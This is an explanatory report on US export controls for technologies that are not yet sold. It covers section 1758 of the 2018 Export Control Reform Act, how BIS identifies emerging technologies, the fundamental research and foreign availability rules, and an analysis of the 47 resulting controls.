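# Export Controls on Technologies Before They Reach the Market: The 2018 Emerging-Technology Process and the 2024 Quantum and Gate-All-Around Rules

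## What is an export control, and why impose one before a product exists?

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain foreign destinations or recipients. Governments use these controls mainly to keep weapons, and civilian items with military uses, away from adversaries. In the United States, the State Department licenses most weapons exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles civilian and "dual-use" items (those with both civilian and military applications) under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Many BIS controls carry out agreements with other governments, above all in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agrees by consensus on a common list of dual-use items. Other controls are unilateral, meaning the United States alone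 imposes them.

Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), enacted in August 2018, requires the executive branch to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" that existing control lists don't cover. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) pursued a similar goal in a different way, with a rule on quantum computers and gate-all-around transistors, the successor to the transistor design in leading chips. Both efforts depend on whether a government can usefully control a technology before anyone sells it, which is difficult partly because of how ordinary export controls work.

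### One item through the system

An automated peptide synthesizer is a laboratory machine that builds short chains of amino acids. Such machines make medicines, and they could also make toxins that today mostly come from living organisms. According to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, what an American manufacturer must do to sell one abroad depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

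Jurisdiction comes before any of these. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR apply to nearly everything located in the United States and to items of US origin wherever they are. They also apply to some foreign-made items, including those whose controlled American content exceeds a set share of their value (usually 25 percent, or 10 percent for destinations such as Iran and Cuba) and certain products that foreign plants make with specified American technology. The synthesizer is in the United States, so it is "subject to the EAR", but that alone does not mean it needs a license.

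The manufacturer next looks for the machine on the Commerce Control List. The list has ten categories, each divided into the same five groups, and every entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains the code. In the synthesizer's entry, 2B352, "2" stands for materials processing, "B" stands for test, inspection and production equipment, and 352 falls in the range for chemical and biological weapons concerns. In the 2024 quantum computer entry, 4A906, "4" stands for computers, "A" stands for equipment, and 906 falls in a range for plurilateral controls, which a group of like-minded states adopts in parallel.

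Most entries set a technical threshold, so an item that matches an entry's heading may still fall outside it. According to *Emerging Technology and Foreign Technology Analysis*, a presentation by BIS division heads Gonzalez and Koren, paragraph k of 2B352 covers only synthesizers that are at least partly automated and can work at a scale of one millimole or more. A smaller machine falls outside the paragraph and, if no other entry describes it, is labeled EAR99, the residual category for everything that is subject to the EAR but not on the list.

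Whether a listed machine needs a license depends partly on its destination. Each entry on the list gives one or more reasons for control, and a table called the Country Chart shows which reasons trigger a license requirement for which countries. An "X" in the cell means that the exporter needs a license or a license exception, which is a standing permission for shipments that meet set conditions. BIS gives the example of an invented entry and a $10,000 item bound for Chad. The chart has an X for Chad, and the item exceeds the $5,000 limit on the exception that the entry allows, so the exporter must qualify for another exception or apply for a license.

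The rules also restrict exports based on the recipient and the use, even for EAR99 items. Without authorization, a seller may not ship an unlisted machine to a party under a denial order or for use in certain weapons programs.

A new invention that no entry describes is EAR99, and its maker can send it to most of the world without asking permission. In 2012, BIS created a series of temporary entries, known as 0Y521, for items that seem to warrant control before a permanent entry exists. BIS described these items as typically emerging technologies, as the law firm Akin Gump recounts in *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018). But officials must still notice the invention and describe it precisely enough for an exporter to tell whether a given machine is covered.

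### Controlling know-how

Three of the five groups on the list contain physical goods, and the other two are software and "technology". Technology here means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. *Technology Definitions*, from the Pentagon's DTSA, says this information can take any form, including blueprints, formulae and conversation. *Export Controlled Technology*, guidance from the American national laboratory SLAC, describes "development" as all stages before serial production, including design research. A technology control can therefore apply before a physical product exists.

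A technology still in research exists mostly as know-how. The prototype may be a single machine that its builders don't intend to ship, but a rival would want the knowledge of how to fabricate and tune it. That knowledge can also leave without any goods being shipped. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), an engineer can "release" technology by talking about it or by letting a visitor look closely at equipment that reveals it.

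The release need not cross a border. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in its own building, the EAR treat this as an export, called a *deemed export*, to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A start-up that gives a newly hired Chinese citizen the process recipe for a controlled device therefore needs the same authorization as if it had emailed the recipe to Shanghai. For a young company or a laboratory that recruits internationally, a new technology entry can restrict who may join a project long before it affects trade.

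### The fundamental research exclusion

Much early research falls outside these controls because the EAR do not cover technology or software that arises from *fundamental research* and that the researchers intend to publish. BIS defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The exclusion applies even if no journal accepts the paper. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, a large segment of academic research qualifies as fundamental research.

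The exclusion applies at the jurisdiction step, before anyone consults the Commerce Control List, so adding an entry to the list does not bring such research under control. If a university group finds a better way to couple two quantum bits and intends to publish it, the group can explain the method to a visiting student from any country, even if an ECCN describes that technology exactly. The EAR also excludes the content of published patents and, with narrow exceptions for some encryption software and firearms files, information that is already public, and a control imposed after publication cannot undo the disclosure.

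The exclusion does have limits, and for hardware they matter a good deal:

- It covers information and software only. USF's *Resources for SRAs*, a university's guidance for its research administrators, warns that export-controlled equipment gets no benefit from it.
- It does not cover controlled technology that someone else supplies so that the research can take place. A chipmaker's confidential process manual stays controlled when a professor borrows it.
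- It ends when the researchers, or their employer, decide to keep results proprietary. From then on the results are subject to the EAR. A short delay to file a patent does not count as such a decision.

Roughly speaking, export controls can cover work that is kept secret but not work that is published, and the same technology can involve both. For example, a professor might publish the principle behind a technology and then found a company that keeps the manufacturing details secret. A control can cover those details, which are often what separates a demonstration from a product. By then, the principle is available to everyone, including laboratories in the countries the control targets.

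### Foreign availability

A control also fails if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. US regulations call this foreign availability, and BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets four tests for it, all of which an item must meet.

| Criterion | Meaning | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The country makes the item or can obtain it from a third country | Marketing material, sales receipts, shipping documents |
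| Non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | Supplier's name and location |
| Sufficient quantity | There is enough supply to make the control ineffective; for an adversary, enough for its military needs | Serial production, excess capacity |
| Comparable quality | The item matches the listed characteristics and is alike in function, performance and service life | Manuals, patents, side-by-side evaluation |

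If the Secretary of Commerce finds that an item meets all four criteria, the national security control is lifted, unless the President decides that lifting it would harm national security. In that case, the President must press the supplying countries' governments to end the supply. The formal procedure covers only controls imposed for national security reasons, and its outdated text still lists Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as "controlled countries".

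Gonzalez and Koren describe how the criteria were applied to dry etching machines, which use plasma to carve patterns into silicon. In 2015 BIS staff visited a Chinese company that made machines meeting the American control threshold, and a chip factory that used one. BIS concluded that foreign availability existed and lifted the national security control. Gate-all-around transistors later required very precise sideways etching, and only members of the Wassenaar Arrangement could supply equipment that worked at the atomic scale. BIS put new controls on dry etching equipment in 2023. Gonzalez and Koren conclude that a control level should be set above what foreign suppliers offer, which means the right level changes as those suppliers improve.

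Nearly all the evidence in the table depends on a product being on the market. A machine that nobody sells has no receipts, serial production or service life. It passes the test easily because no foreign supplier has it either, but passing is little indication of how long foreign suppliers will lack it. BIS therefore has to forecast laboratory progress by estimating what Gonzalez and Koren call "timelines to parity", the time a foreign developer would need to catch up.

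### The dilemma of control

Controls are therefore hard to time. Early in a technology's life, a control can work with little commercial harm, because only a few groups have the know-how, rivals have no substitute to buy, and no industry yet depends on foreign sales. But officials do not know which of several designs will win or which technical specification will track military value. A few years later they may know both, though by then the research has been published and factories in other countries are running.

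David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, set out the standard version of the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young enough to change easily, he argued, too little is known about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the car, which society could still have shaped easily in 1908, when nobody could foresee leaded petrol or urban smog. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), trace the quoted passage to page 19 and find that later writers cite it far more often than they engage with the argument around it.

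BIS controlled peptide synthesizers in December 2024, after they had reached the market. Officials could name a clear threshold by then, but firms based in Britain and Sweden were already selling the machines, as were several American firms. Gonzalez and Koren put the global market for peptide synthesis at about $780 million in 2023. An American control alone would have sent customers to Europe, so the control depended on partner governments.

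Collingridge was concerned with harm to the society that adopts a technology, whereas export controls address harm from a rival's use of it, which changes the dilemma somewhat. In his account, late control is hard because other technologies come to depend on the first one. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, stresses the constituencies that form around a technology and defend it. Export controls imposed late face both obstacles as well as foreign supply, which no American regulation can undo. Predicting harm early is somewhat easier, because officials need to foresee only whether a foreign military or intelligence service would gain from the technology, and from roughly what level of performance, rather than every social effect.

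How much they can foresee also varies. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that most technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The consequences of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908, because people already knew so much about cars. By the same reasoning, a better transistor for familiar chips should be easier to judge early than a computer that works on a new principle.

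Collingridge's remedy was to favor decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake shows up quickly and costs little to reverse. Croy replies that nobody can estimate early on what that flexibility will cost or be worth. The objection has some force here, because the two mistakes a government can make are not equally easy to detect or reverse.

One possible error is a *false alarm*, a control on a technology that never matters. BIS can repeal the entry, but it cannot easily undo its effects. Akin Gump argues that unilateral controls tend to discourage research and investment at home, and a laboratory that moved abroad to avoid deemed-export licensing may not return. The other error is a *miss*, a technology that turns out to matter but that nobody controlled in time. This loss can be permanent, because a license requirement cannot retrieve published know-how or close a foreign production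 line. Both errors are hard to see as they happen. A false alarm produces few license applications, but so does a control that successfully deters exporters from trying. A miss may come to light only when the foreign product appears.

### What counts as pre-commercial

To judge how early a technology is in its development, American agencies reviewing it for control consider, among other factors, its *technology readiness level*. NASA devised this scale to measure engineering maturity. It runs from 1, where scientists have observed the basic principles, through laboratory tests and prototypes, to 9, where the complete system has worked in operation. The scale does not measure sales, so a one-off machine built for a single government customer can reach level 9 without ever having a market.

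The market is the better test of whether a control came before the product. In this report, a technology is *pre-commercial* if no supplier in any country sells it in volume on the date exporters must comply with the control, even if officials began their work years earlier. A technology is still pre-commercial if a handful of prototypes have been sold to research institutes. It stops being pre-commercial once a single Chinese or European company sells it in volume, even if no American firm has a product. The peptide synthesizer clearly does not meet this definition.

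## What does the 2018 law require, and how is a technology identified?

Section 1758 grew out of a debate over the powers of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments in American businesses for national security risks. In 2018 Congress was rewriting those powers, mainly out of concern about China, through the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA). As introduced, the bill would also have let CFIUS review some outbound investments. Akin Gump describes these as deals, such as overseas joint ventures, in which an American "critical technology" company would hand over intellectual property and related support. The sponsors wanted the government to be able to block such a deal when the technology was important but missing from the export control lists.

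Over many hearings, a consensus formed that this approach was both too broad and too narrow. CFIUS would have had to review many harmless joint ventures, yet a company barred from sharing a process with a Chinese partner in a joint venture could still have sold that partner the same process under an ordinary contract. Export controls apply to a technology whatever form the deal takes, so Congress dropped the outbound provision and told the export control agencies to search harder for technologies that their lists missed. The U.S. Congress's *HR 5841*, the investment bill that the House passed, included export control reform as Title VIII. The investment and export control reforms both became law on August 13, 2018, as parts of the annual defense authorization act.

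As Akin Gump points out, BIS could already impose unilateral controls on new technologies before section 1758, and the temporary 0Y521 entries gave it a procedure for doing so. Section 1758 made it mandatory to look for such technologies, with required steps and regular reports. The wider act, ECRA, also gave the EAR a legal basis with no expiration date; for most of the previous two decades, the regulations had depended on an emergency declaration that presidents renewed every year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

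### The statute step by step

Section 1758 appears as section 4817 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, where it fills about three pages. A version of section 4817, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, that is current to April 2026 shows no amendment since 2018.

The President must establish and lead a "regular, ongoing interagency process" in coordination with the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, and with other agencies where appropriate. Congress required the agencies to work together, although some proposals in the FIRRMA debate would have let CFIUS, or a single department such as Defense, choose technologies for control. In practice BIS leads, because it writes the regulations that contain any new control.

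The agencies can identify a technology only if it is "essential to the national security of the United States" and does not already fall into one of five other categories of "critical technologies" in the CFIUS statute, which include weapons, nuclear equipment and items under multilateral export controls. Akin Gump reads the word "essential" as a deliberate limit. The statute does not allow controls under this section for purely economic reasons, such as protecting an industry, although some participants in the debate had raised that possibility.

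The statute defines neither "emerging" nor "foundational". Examples raised in the debate ranged from gene editing and robotics to hydrogen fuel cells and "big data". Gonzalez and Koren explain that BIS now calls both kinds "Section 1758 technologies", so officials don't have to classify each candidate as one or the other. Without definitions, the statute also has no test of novelty, so a technology can qualify after years on the market if it is essential to national security and no list covers it.

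To find candidates, the agencies must draw on four sources of information:

- public information
- classified information, including material from the Director of National Intelligence
- information from CFIUS reviews and investigations
- advice from BIS's technical advisory committees

The export control agencies were already members of CFIUS and had long used what they learned there. The statute made this mandatory, so a foreign investor's interest in a small company can now formally prompt them to examine the company's technology.

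The agencies must also consider three factors: the technology's development in other countries, the effect that controls may have on its development in the United States, and how effectively controls would limit its spread abroad. No single factor rules out a control. Akin Gump concludes that BIS may control a technology that foreign laboratories are also developing, but that the likely harm to American research makes a unilateral control hard to justify.

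The process must include a notice and comment period, in which BIS publishes its plans and the public can respond. Akin Gump calls this the most critical step for industry because companies often know more than the government about their foreign competitors. The firm advises companies to name the foreign supplier and attach its brochures, because officials cannot check a general assertion that a technology is widely available.

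Public comment takes time, but the statute also allows interim controls. BIS can tell a particular company that it needs a license for an export that would not normally require one. For example, if a company planned to release an unlisted technology through a joint venture, BIS could stop that transfer without restricting anyone else. Akin Gump observes that FIRRMA's sponsors had wanted roughly this power for CFIUS, and that Congress placed it in a parenthetical in section 1758.

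BIS has wide discretion over how strict a control should be, but it must consider which countries already face restrictions, who might use the technology, and for what. At a minimum, subject to the exceptions below, it must require a license for exports to any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. These countries include China, Russia and Iran. BIS can choose not to require a license for exports to other countries, such as Japan or Germany. When a joint venture applies for a license, BIS may require it to identify any foreign person with significant ownership of its foreign participants.

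Two exceptions are mandatory. BIS may not use section 1758 to control anything covered by section 1702(b) of the same title, which protects personal communications and informational materials such as publications, among other things. Nor may it control a technology if another law prohibits the regulation of its export. BIS can write further exceptions of its own, and the statute lists five kinds of transaction for which it need not require a license:

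- the sale of a finished item, with associated technology, that the American seller generally makes available to its customers
- the sale of a product together with integration or similar services that the seller generally offers
- the transfer of equipment and the technology to operate it, if the recipient could not use the equipment to produce critical technologies
- the purchase of goods or services, including manufacturing, from a foreign supplier that gains no right to use the buyer's technology for anything else
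- contributions to industry standards

Akin Gump interprets these exceptions as reflecting a concern with the ability to manufacture important items abroad rather than with the finished items. The exceptions for finished items and bundled services offer little for a technology that nobody sells yet, because the developer has no product that it generally makes available. The exception for foreign suppliers could matter a great deal to a start-up that pays an overseas factory to make its prototype chips. But all five exceptions are optional, so a company can rely on one only if BIS writes it into the rule.

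After a technology is identified, the Secretary of State must propose that the relevant multilateral regime add it to its list. If the regime has not done so within three years of the proposal, the head of the responsible agency "may determine" whether national security still justifies a unilateral control. The statute does not end the control automatically or specify what happens if the agency head makes no determination. The issue has seldom arisen, because 46 of the 47 controls that BIS attributes to section 1758 came through multilateral regimes.

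Every 180 days, the Secretary of Commerce must report on these actions to CFIUS and to eight congressional committees, four in each chamber. Akin Gump expected in 2018 that having to report progress would keep the work a high priority for each administration. The section also preserves the government's other powers over exports, which left BIS free to control new technologies by other routes.

### The link to investment review

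A section 1758 control also affects who can invest in a company. FIRRMA lists six categories of "critical technologies," and the sixth is emerging and foundational technologies controlled under section 1758. CFIUS regulations require a filing for certain foreign investments in an American business that develops or makes a critical technology. The requirement generally applies if the business would need a US authorization to export the technology to the investor. The parties must file at least 30 days before they complete the deal. A minority stake that doesn't give the investor control can still require a filing if it comes with a board seat or access to nonpublic technical information.

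Suppose a U.S. start-up is developing a new kind of processor and has not sold any yet. If no control list covers the design, a Chinese fund can usually buy a tenth of the company and take a board seat without a filing. Once BIS controls the design under section 1758 and requires a license to export it to China, the same deal requires a filing, even if the start-up has no plans to export. Young hardware companies usually raise money long before they ship products, so the investment rules may affect them before export licensing does.

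The filing duty applies only once a control is in force, so it does not cover technologies still under discussion. For CFIUS, Section 1758 matters most when BIS imposes a control unilaterally. It makes little difference when BIS adds an item under a multilateral agreement, because such items already form a separate category of critical technologies.

### Who looks for candidates

Within BIS, the Emerging Technology Division, part of the Office of Technology Evaluation, searches for emerging technologies. According to BIS's *Emerging Technology Division*, its staff use intelligence and global trade data to assess a technology's maturity, its supply chain, the strength of the American lead and the availability of foreign equivalents. The division also reproduces a list of 14 critical fields from the White House's August 2026 science and technology strategy, including quantum information, semiconductors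 and "future computing technologies". Inclusion on that list imposes no license requirement. Officials still have to identify a specific item within a field that they can describe in a regulation.

The division chairs the Emerging Technology Steering Committee, where the agencies decide which items to examine more closely. Defense, Energy and State are the core members. Gonzalez and Koren write that other agencies should take part, particularly those that fund research, and that participation by the intelligence agencies is critical. Each member is expected to submit candidates and supply technical experts from its own department. When the committee takes up an item, a small interagency group evaluates it in full. The group aims to produce a proposed rule for public comment and, if appropriate, a proposal to a multilateral regime.

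The Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee, which the statute mentions under an earlier name, gives BIS outside advice. Congress told it to identify technologies that "may be developed over a period of 5 years or 10 years". According to BIS's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee (ETTAC)*, the committee should find them as early as possible in their development, in the United States and abroad. Of its ten named members in March 2026, four worked for General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Qualcomm and Applied Materials, and six were university professors or deans, one of whom was also a company's chief technology officer.

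Congress wanted at least half the committee's members to hold security clearances so officials could share classified information with them. BIS's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2026), filed that August, requires every member to hold or obtain a top-level clearance, though members can do unclassified work while they wait. They must also sign nondisclosure agreements, and they receive no pay or travel expenses. The charter allows up to 50 members and calls for a meeting at least every 120 days. It puts the committee's annual operating cost at $27,498, including 30 percent of one staff member's time. The committee can offer expert opinion on that budget, but it can hardly commission its own study of foreign laboratories.

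Gonzalez and Koren give one example of the committee's work. It started a review of the testing limits in three existing entries on microchips that can withstand radiation in space. The review found that the controls suited chips built for high radiation ("radiation-hardened"), but that those on less robust "radiation-tolerant" chips deserved further study. In October 2024 BIS proposed a license exception for commercial space activities but excluded both kinds of chip. The committee can therefore prompt officials to reconsider old controls as well as propose new ones.

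### Six headings and one machine

The steering committee reviews each candidate under six headings. Gonzalez and Koren illustrate them with the automated peptide synthesizer.

| Heading | Main questions | Findings on peptide synthesizers |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, maturity and adoption | Is it of US origin? How mature is it? Is the market likely to adopt it? | At least partly of US origin; on sale in the United States and abroad; in use in various industries |
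| National security concerns | What military, intelligence or other harmful uses could it have? | Could become a simpler, more reliable way to make peptides, including toxins |
| Export controls review | Could officials administer a control? Would it hurt US competitiveness or protect a military advantage? | Existing controls covered toxins and related technology but not this equipment; clear technical limits would make a control enforceable |
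| Applications and enabling technologies | What are its present uses and military risks? What specialized equipment does it need? | Several dozen small-peptide drugs on the market and more in development; relies on software, reagents, microelectronics and robotics |
| US industrial landscape | How large is the market? Which US companies or institutions would export it? | Several US makers; a global market of about $780 million in 2023, including services |
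| Foreign availability | Who develops it abroad? Would partner governments adopt similar controls? | Makers in Britain and Sweden; cooperation with partners critical |

The headings cover the statute's three factors and add practical questions, such as whether an exporter could tell if a control applied. Gonzalez and Koren give no weights or passing scores, so the result depends on how the agencies judge the answers together. Export controls already covered certain toxins, but the security concern with the synthesizers was that a buyer who could not get a toxin might buy a machine to make it.

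BIS still had to cover the worrying machines without covering every synthesizer in a university laboratory. It relied mainly on a threshold of 1 millimole for a machine's "system synthesis scale". A millimole is a fixed number of molecules, so its weight depends on the peptide. For a chain of ten amino acids, it weighs about one gram. Because the threshold concerns capacity, a manufacturer can check a machine's specifications against it without knowing what the customer plans to make.

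The rule took effect as a multilateral control in December 2024 through the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates controls on items useful for chemical and biological weapons. This dealt with part of the foreign supply problem, because Britain and Sweden both belong to the group.

The statute allows a machine already on sale in several countries to be classed as an emerging technology, though it would not be one by ordinary commercial standards. The new development was the prospect that chemical synthesis would replace biological production as a source of toxins. The machine's availability made the review easier in some ways, because officials could look up the makers, estimate the market and compare the specifications of actual machines. For a laboratory prototype, they would have had to forecast most of this.

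### Who runs the process in 2026

BIS has about 500 staff. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, report that a series of longtime officials left in the first year of President Trump's second term and that the flow of new regulations slowed. The administration forced out one of them, Matthew Borman, after decades of government service, according to Air Freight News' *Trump administration pushes out top China export policy official, sources say*. Borman was the second-ranking official in Export Administration, the branch that writes and administers the controls.

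The Assistant Secretary for Export Administration heads that branch and is formally responsible for overseeing the advisory committee. Trump chose Landon Heid for the post in February 2025 and withdrew the nomination that autumn, as Freifeld reported for Reuters. In May 2026, BIS listed Steven Haines as performing the duties of the post. Haines moved to another Commerce Department position on June 3, according to the International Trade Administration's *Steven Haines Sworn In as Assistant Secretary of Commerce* (2026). By November, BIS listed Noah Jaffe as performing the duties, and the post of Deputy Under Secretary for Policy was vacant.

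Jeffrey Kessler remained the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, and Jessica Curyto remained the deputy assistant secretary whose portfolio includes the Office of Technology Evaluation. The Federal Register (2026) notice for the advisory committee's June 2 meeting lists Kevin Coyne, who directed that office in early 2025, as the committee's liaison officer.

BIS now gets outside advice from fewer technical advisory committees. In early 2025 it had six, including separate ones for information systems, sensors, and materials and equipment. In November 2026 BIS's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* listed two: the emerging technology committee and a new one on deregulation and simplification. The emerging technology committee now has to advise on every category of the Commerce Control List.

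BIS's new money has gone mainly to enforcement. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS received a $44 million budget increase for fiscal year 2026 and then began hiring, mostly agents and overseas officers. For 2027, BIS has requested another $215 million, enough to more than double its enforcement team. The added staff can catch more violations of existing controls, but they do little to help the steering committee identify new technologies to control.

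BIS does not always write its own major rules. In November 2026 it issued an interim final rule on remote access to advanced AI chips, which BIS (2026) said was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Section 1758 names neither of them. The rule covered access to existing products, so it is weak evidence of how officials would handle a new technology. In December 2026 the newest entry on BIS's list of section 1758 technologies was still the peptide synthesizer, which was controlled under the previous administration.

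## What did the process produce, and why was it slow?

By BIS's count, section 1758 had produced 47 controls by early 2025. Gonzalez and Koren report that other governments had agreed to 46 of them through the Wassenaar Arrangement or the Australia Group. The United States imposed the other one alone, and it expired in January 2023. More than half of the 47 cover chemicals and toxins, and very few cover a technology that nobody was selling yet.

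### Two requests for advice

BIS began in November 2018, three months after the law passed, with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency asks for advice before it drafts a rule. BIS's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) listed 14 "representative" categories of technology and gave the public 30 days to comment. Four of them bore directly on computing hardware:

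- artificial intelligence, with 11 examples that included AI chipsets
- microprocessors, such as systems-on-chip and memory stacked on a chip
- advanced computing, with the single example of "memory-centric logic", which generally means chips that compute in or close to their memory
- quantum information and sensing, including quantum computing

The other ten were just as broad. Robotics included "smart dust", and advanced materials included functional textiles. BIS wanted help finding specific technologies within the categories that it could control without harming American leadership in science and manufacturing. It did not propose to control whole categories. It also asked how to define "emerging", and how mature a technology should be before officials consider a control. It said it would not try to extend its jurisdiction to fundamental research.

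BIS promised a separate notice on foundational technologies, which appeared 21 months later. *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020) listed no categories. BIS suggested looking at products that it already restricted only for military users, such as chipmaking equipment, lasers, sensors and underwater systems. It also proposed looking at smuggling, since repeated attempts to obtain an item illegally may show that a foreign military depends on it. Smuggling can help identify important products already on the market, but not technologies that haven't yet been turned into products. BIS expected the notice to lead to new entries on the control list or stricter controls, but it never issued a rule for a technology that it labeled foundational.

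### The 47 controls

The total comes from eight rules, with each chemical and toxin counted as one control. The last column shows whether each item was pre-commercial, meaning not yet sold in volume anywhere.

| Date | Items (number of controls) | Route | Pre-commercial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Microwave transistors; software that protects electronics from an electromagnetic pulse; post-quantum cryptography; underwater listening devices; aircraft that launch space rockets (5) | Wassenaar | Pulse software yes; aircraft unclear; others no |
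| January 2020 | Software that trains AI to analyze geospatial images (1) | Unilateral | Unclear |
| June 2020 | 24 precursor chemicals; single-use chambers for growing cells and microbes (25) | Australia Group | No |
| October 2020 | Hybrid machine tools; software for extreme ultraviolet chip masks; wafer finishing for 5-nanometer chips; digital forensics tools; surveillance software; sub-orbital craft (6) | Wassenaar | Sub-orbital craft unclear; others probably not |
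| October 2021 | Software for machines that assemble DNA and RNA (1) | Australia Group | Unclear |
| August 2022 | Gallium oxide and diamond substrates; design software for gate-all-around chips; pressure gain combustion (4) | Wassenaar | Combustion yes; substrates probably; software unclear |
| January 2023 | Marine toxins (4) | Australia Group | No |
| December 2024 | Automated peptide synthesizers (1) | Australia Group | No |

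These classifications rest partly on what BIS wrote about each market, and some are judgment calls. The two clearest cases are the pulse software and the combustion technology. In *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2019), BIS described the pulse software as still in research and development and expected products within a few years. Pressure gain combustion raises the pressure inside an engine's combustor, where a conventional gas turbine loses pressure. It could make gas turbines more than 10 percent more efficient. In *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022), BIS reported substantial research but had not identified any engine in production that used it.

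Gallium oxide and diamond are harder to classify. Both can serve as the substrate, or base layer, for electronic devices that tolerate higher voltages and temperatures than the best current ones. BIS described the devices as still in development, but the control covers the substrates, which a supplier can sell to laboratories before anyone sells a finished device. Spacecraft are also hard to classify, because companies build few of them and often operate them themselves. Several firms were building air-launch systems in 2019, but even a mature launch aircraft might never sell "in volume."

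Two of the 47 controls, or about 4 percent, were therefore clearly pre-commercial. Counting the substrates raises the total to four, or 9 percent, and counting the five unclear items as well would raise it to nine, or 19 percent. These shares are low partly because 28 of the 47 controls cover chemicals and toxins. Of the other 19 controls, at least two and at most nine were pre-commercial.

Many of the others responded to new uses for products already on the market. Digital forensics tools, for example, break into locked phones and computers. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2020) that police were once their main users, but soldiers had begun using them to extract information from devices found on the battlefield. BIS controlled the tools but exempted the know-how behind them. The techniques were already well known, and security researchers routinely exchanged them when responding to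 attacks.

None of the 47 controls covers a computer or a processor. The closest are controls on materials, software and methods for making chips, and on one type of high-frequency transistor. None covers memory-centric logic, robotics or brain-computer interfaces either, although BIS asked for comments on brain-computer interfaces in October 2021.

### How much did section 1758 add?

Some of these controls would probably have existed without the 2018 law. Wassenaar members update their common list every December, and BIS traditionally adopts all the changes together the following year. In 2019, BIS picked out the five items it considered new and essential to national security and published those early, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Imposes Controls on Five Types of 'Emerging Technologies'*. Wassenaar members had agreed to those items in December 2018, four months after the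 law passed. The public was still commenting on the 14 categories then, so the new identification process is unlikely to have found those items.

For the next group, designation as emerging technologies brought controls forward by almost six months. BIS controlled six technologies from the December 2019 agreement in October 2020. It adopted the rest of the agreement in March 2021, in BIS's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021), which dealt with matters such as shotguns for slaughtering livestock. American officials may also have proposed some later items because of section 1758, in which case the law did more than speed up controls, but the published rules don't show which government proposed each item.

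### The control that lapsed

Gonzalez and Koren do not name the unilateral control that expired, but only one fits their description. On January 6, 2020, BIS began requiring a license to export certain software for analyzing geospatial imagery, such as satellite pictures, to any country except Canada. BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) placed the software in the temporary 0Y521 series without citing section 1758. BIS's later *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) called the software an emerging technology and described the control as consistent with that section.

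The control was narrow. It covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI often used to recognize images. The software also had to do four things:

- let a user mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house, through a graphical interface
- adjust the examples for differences in scale, color and rotation
- train the network on them
- use the trained network to find the object in other images

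A program that lacked any one of these features was not covered. A developer who trained the same network by typing commands instead of using a graphical interface could have exported the software without this license.

An entry in the 0Y521 series lasts one year. BIS may extend it twice, by one year each time, if the United States has asked the relevant multilateral regime to adopt the control. The US government made its proposal to Wassenaar within the first year. But the pandemic kept Wassenaar from formally meeting in 2020, and its limited discussions in 2021 left too little time for the proposal. BIS extended the control in January 2021 and again in January 2022.

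The regulations allowed a further extension if the Under Secretary in charge of BIS found it to be in the national interest, and they required BIS to publish that finding. Instead, according to BIS's table of temporary entries, the software became EAR99, the category for unlisted items, on January 6, 2023. A copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, checked in June 2026, still included the expired entry.

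The pandemic explains the first two years of delay at Wassenaar but not the third. By then, consensus required the agreement of Russia, a member that had invaded Ukraine in February 2022. BIS let the control lapse even though it could have kept it. It may have concluded that an American control on such software was no longer worth having, but it gave no public explanation.

### Complaints from Congress and the end of a distinction

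In November 2019, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer wrote to Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross to urge faster action. In June 2021, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published *Unfinished Business*, a report criticizing Commerce for failing to carry out its part of the 2018 reforms. The commission was also concerned about the effect of this failure on investment screening.

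By its own count, BIS had already added 37 controls by then, but 25 of them came from a single Australia Group rule on chemicals and laboratory equipment. It had added none in most of the fields in the 2018 notice and had not identified any foundational technologies. The high total was therefore consistent with the commission's complaint.

In May 2022, BIS stopped trying to distinguish emerging from foundational technologies. It announced the change in *Commerce Control List* (2022), a proposal to control four marine toxins. In *Commerce Department Plan to Nix "Emerging" and "Foundational" Technologies Distinction*, Morrison Foerster called the proposal otherwise routine and noted that people waiting for BIS to explain the difference might never get an answer.

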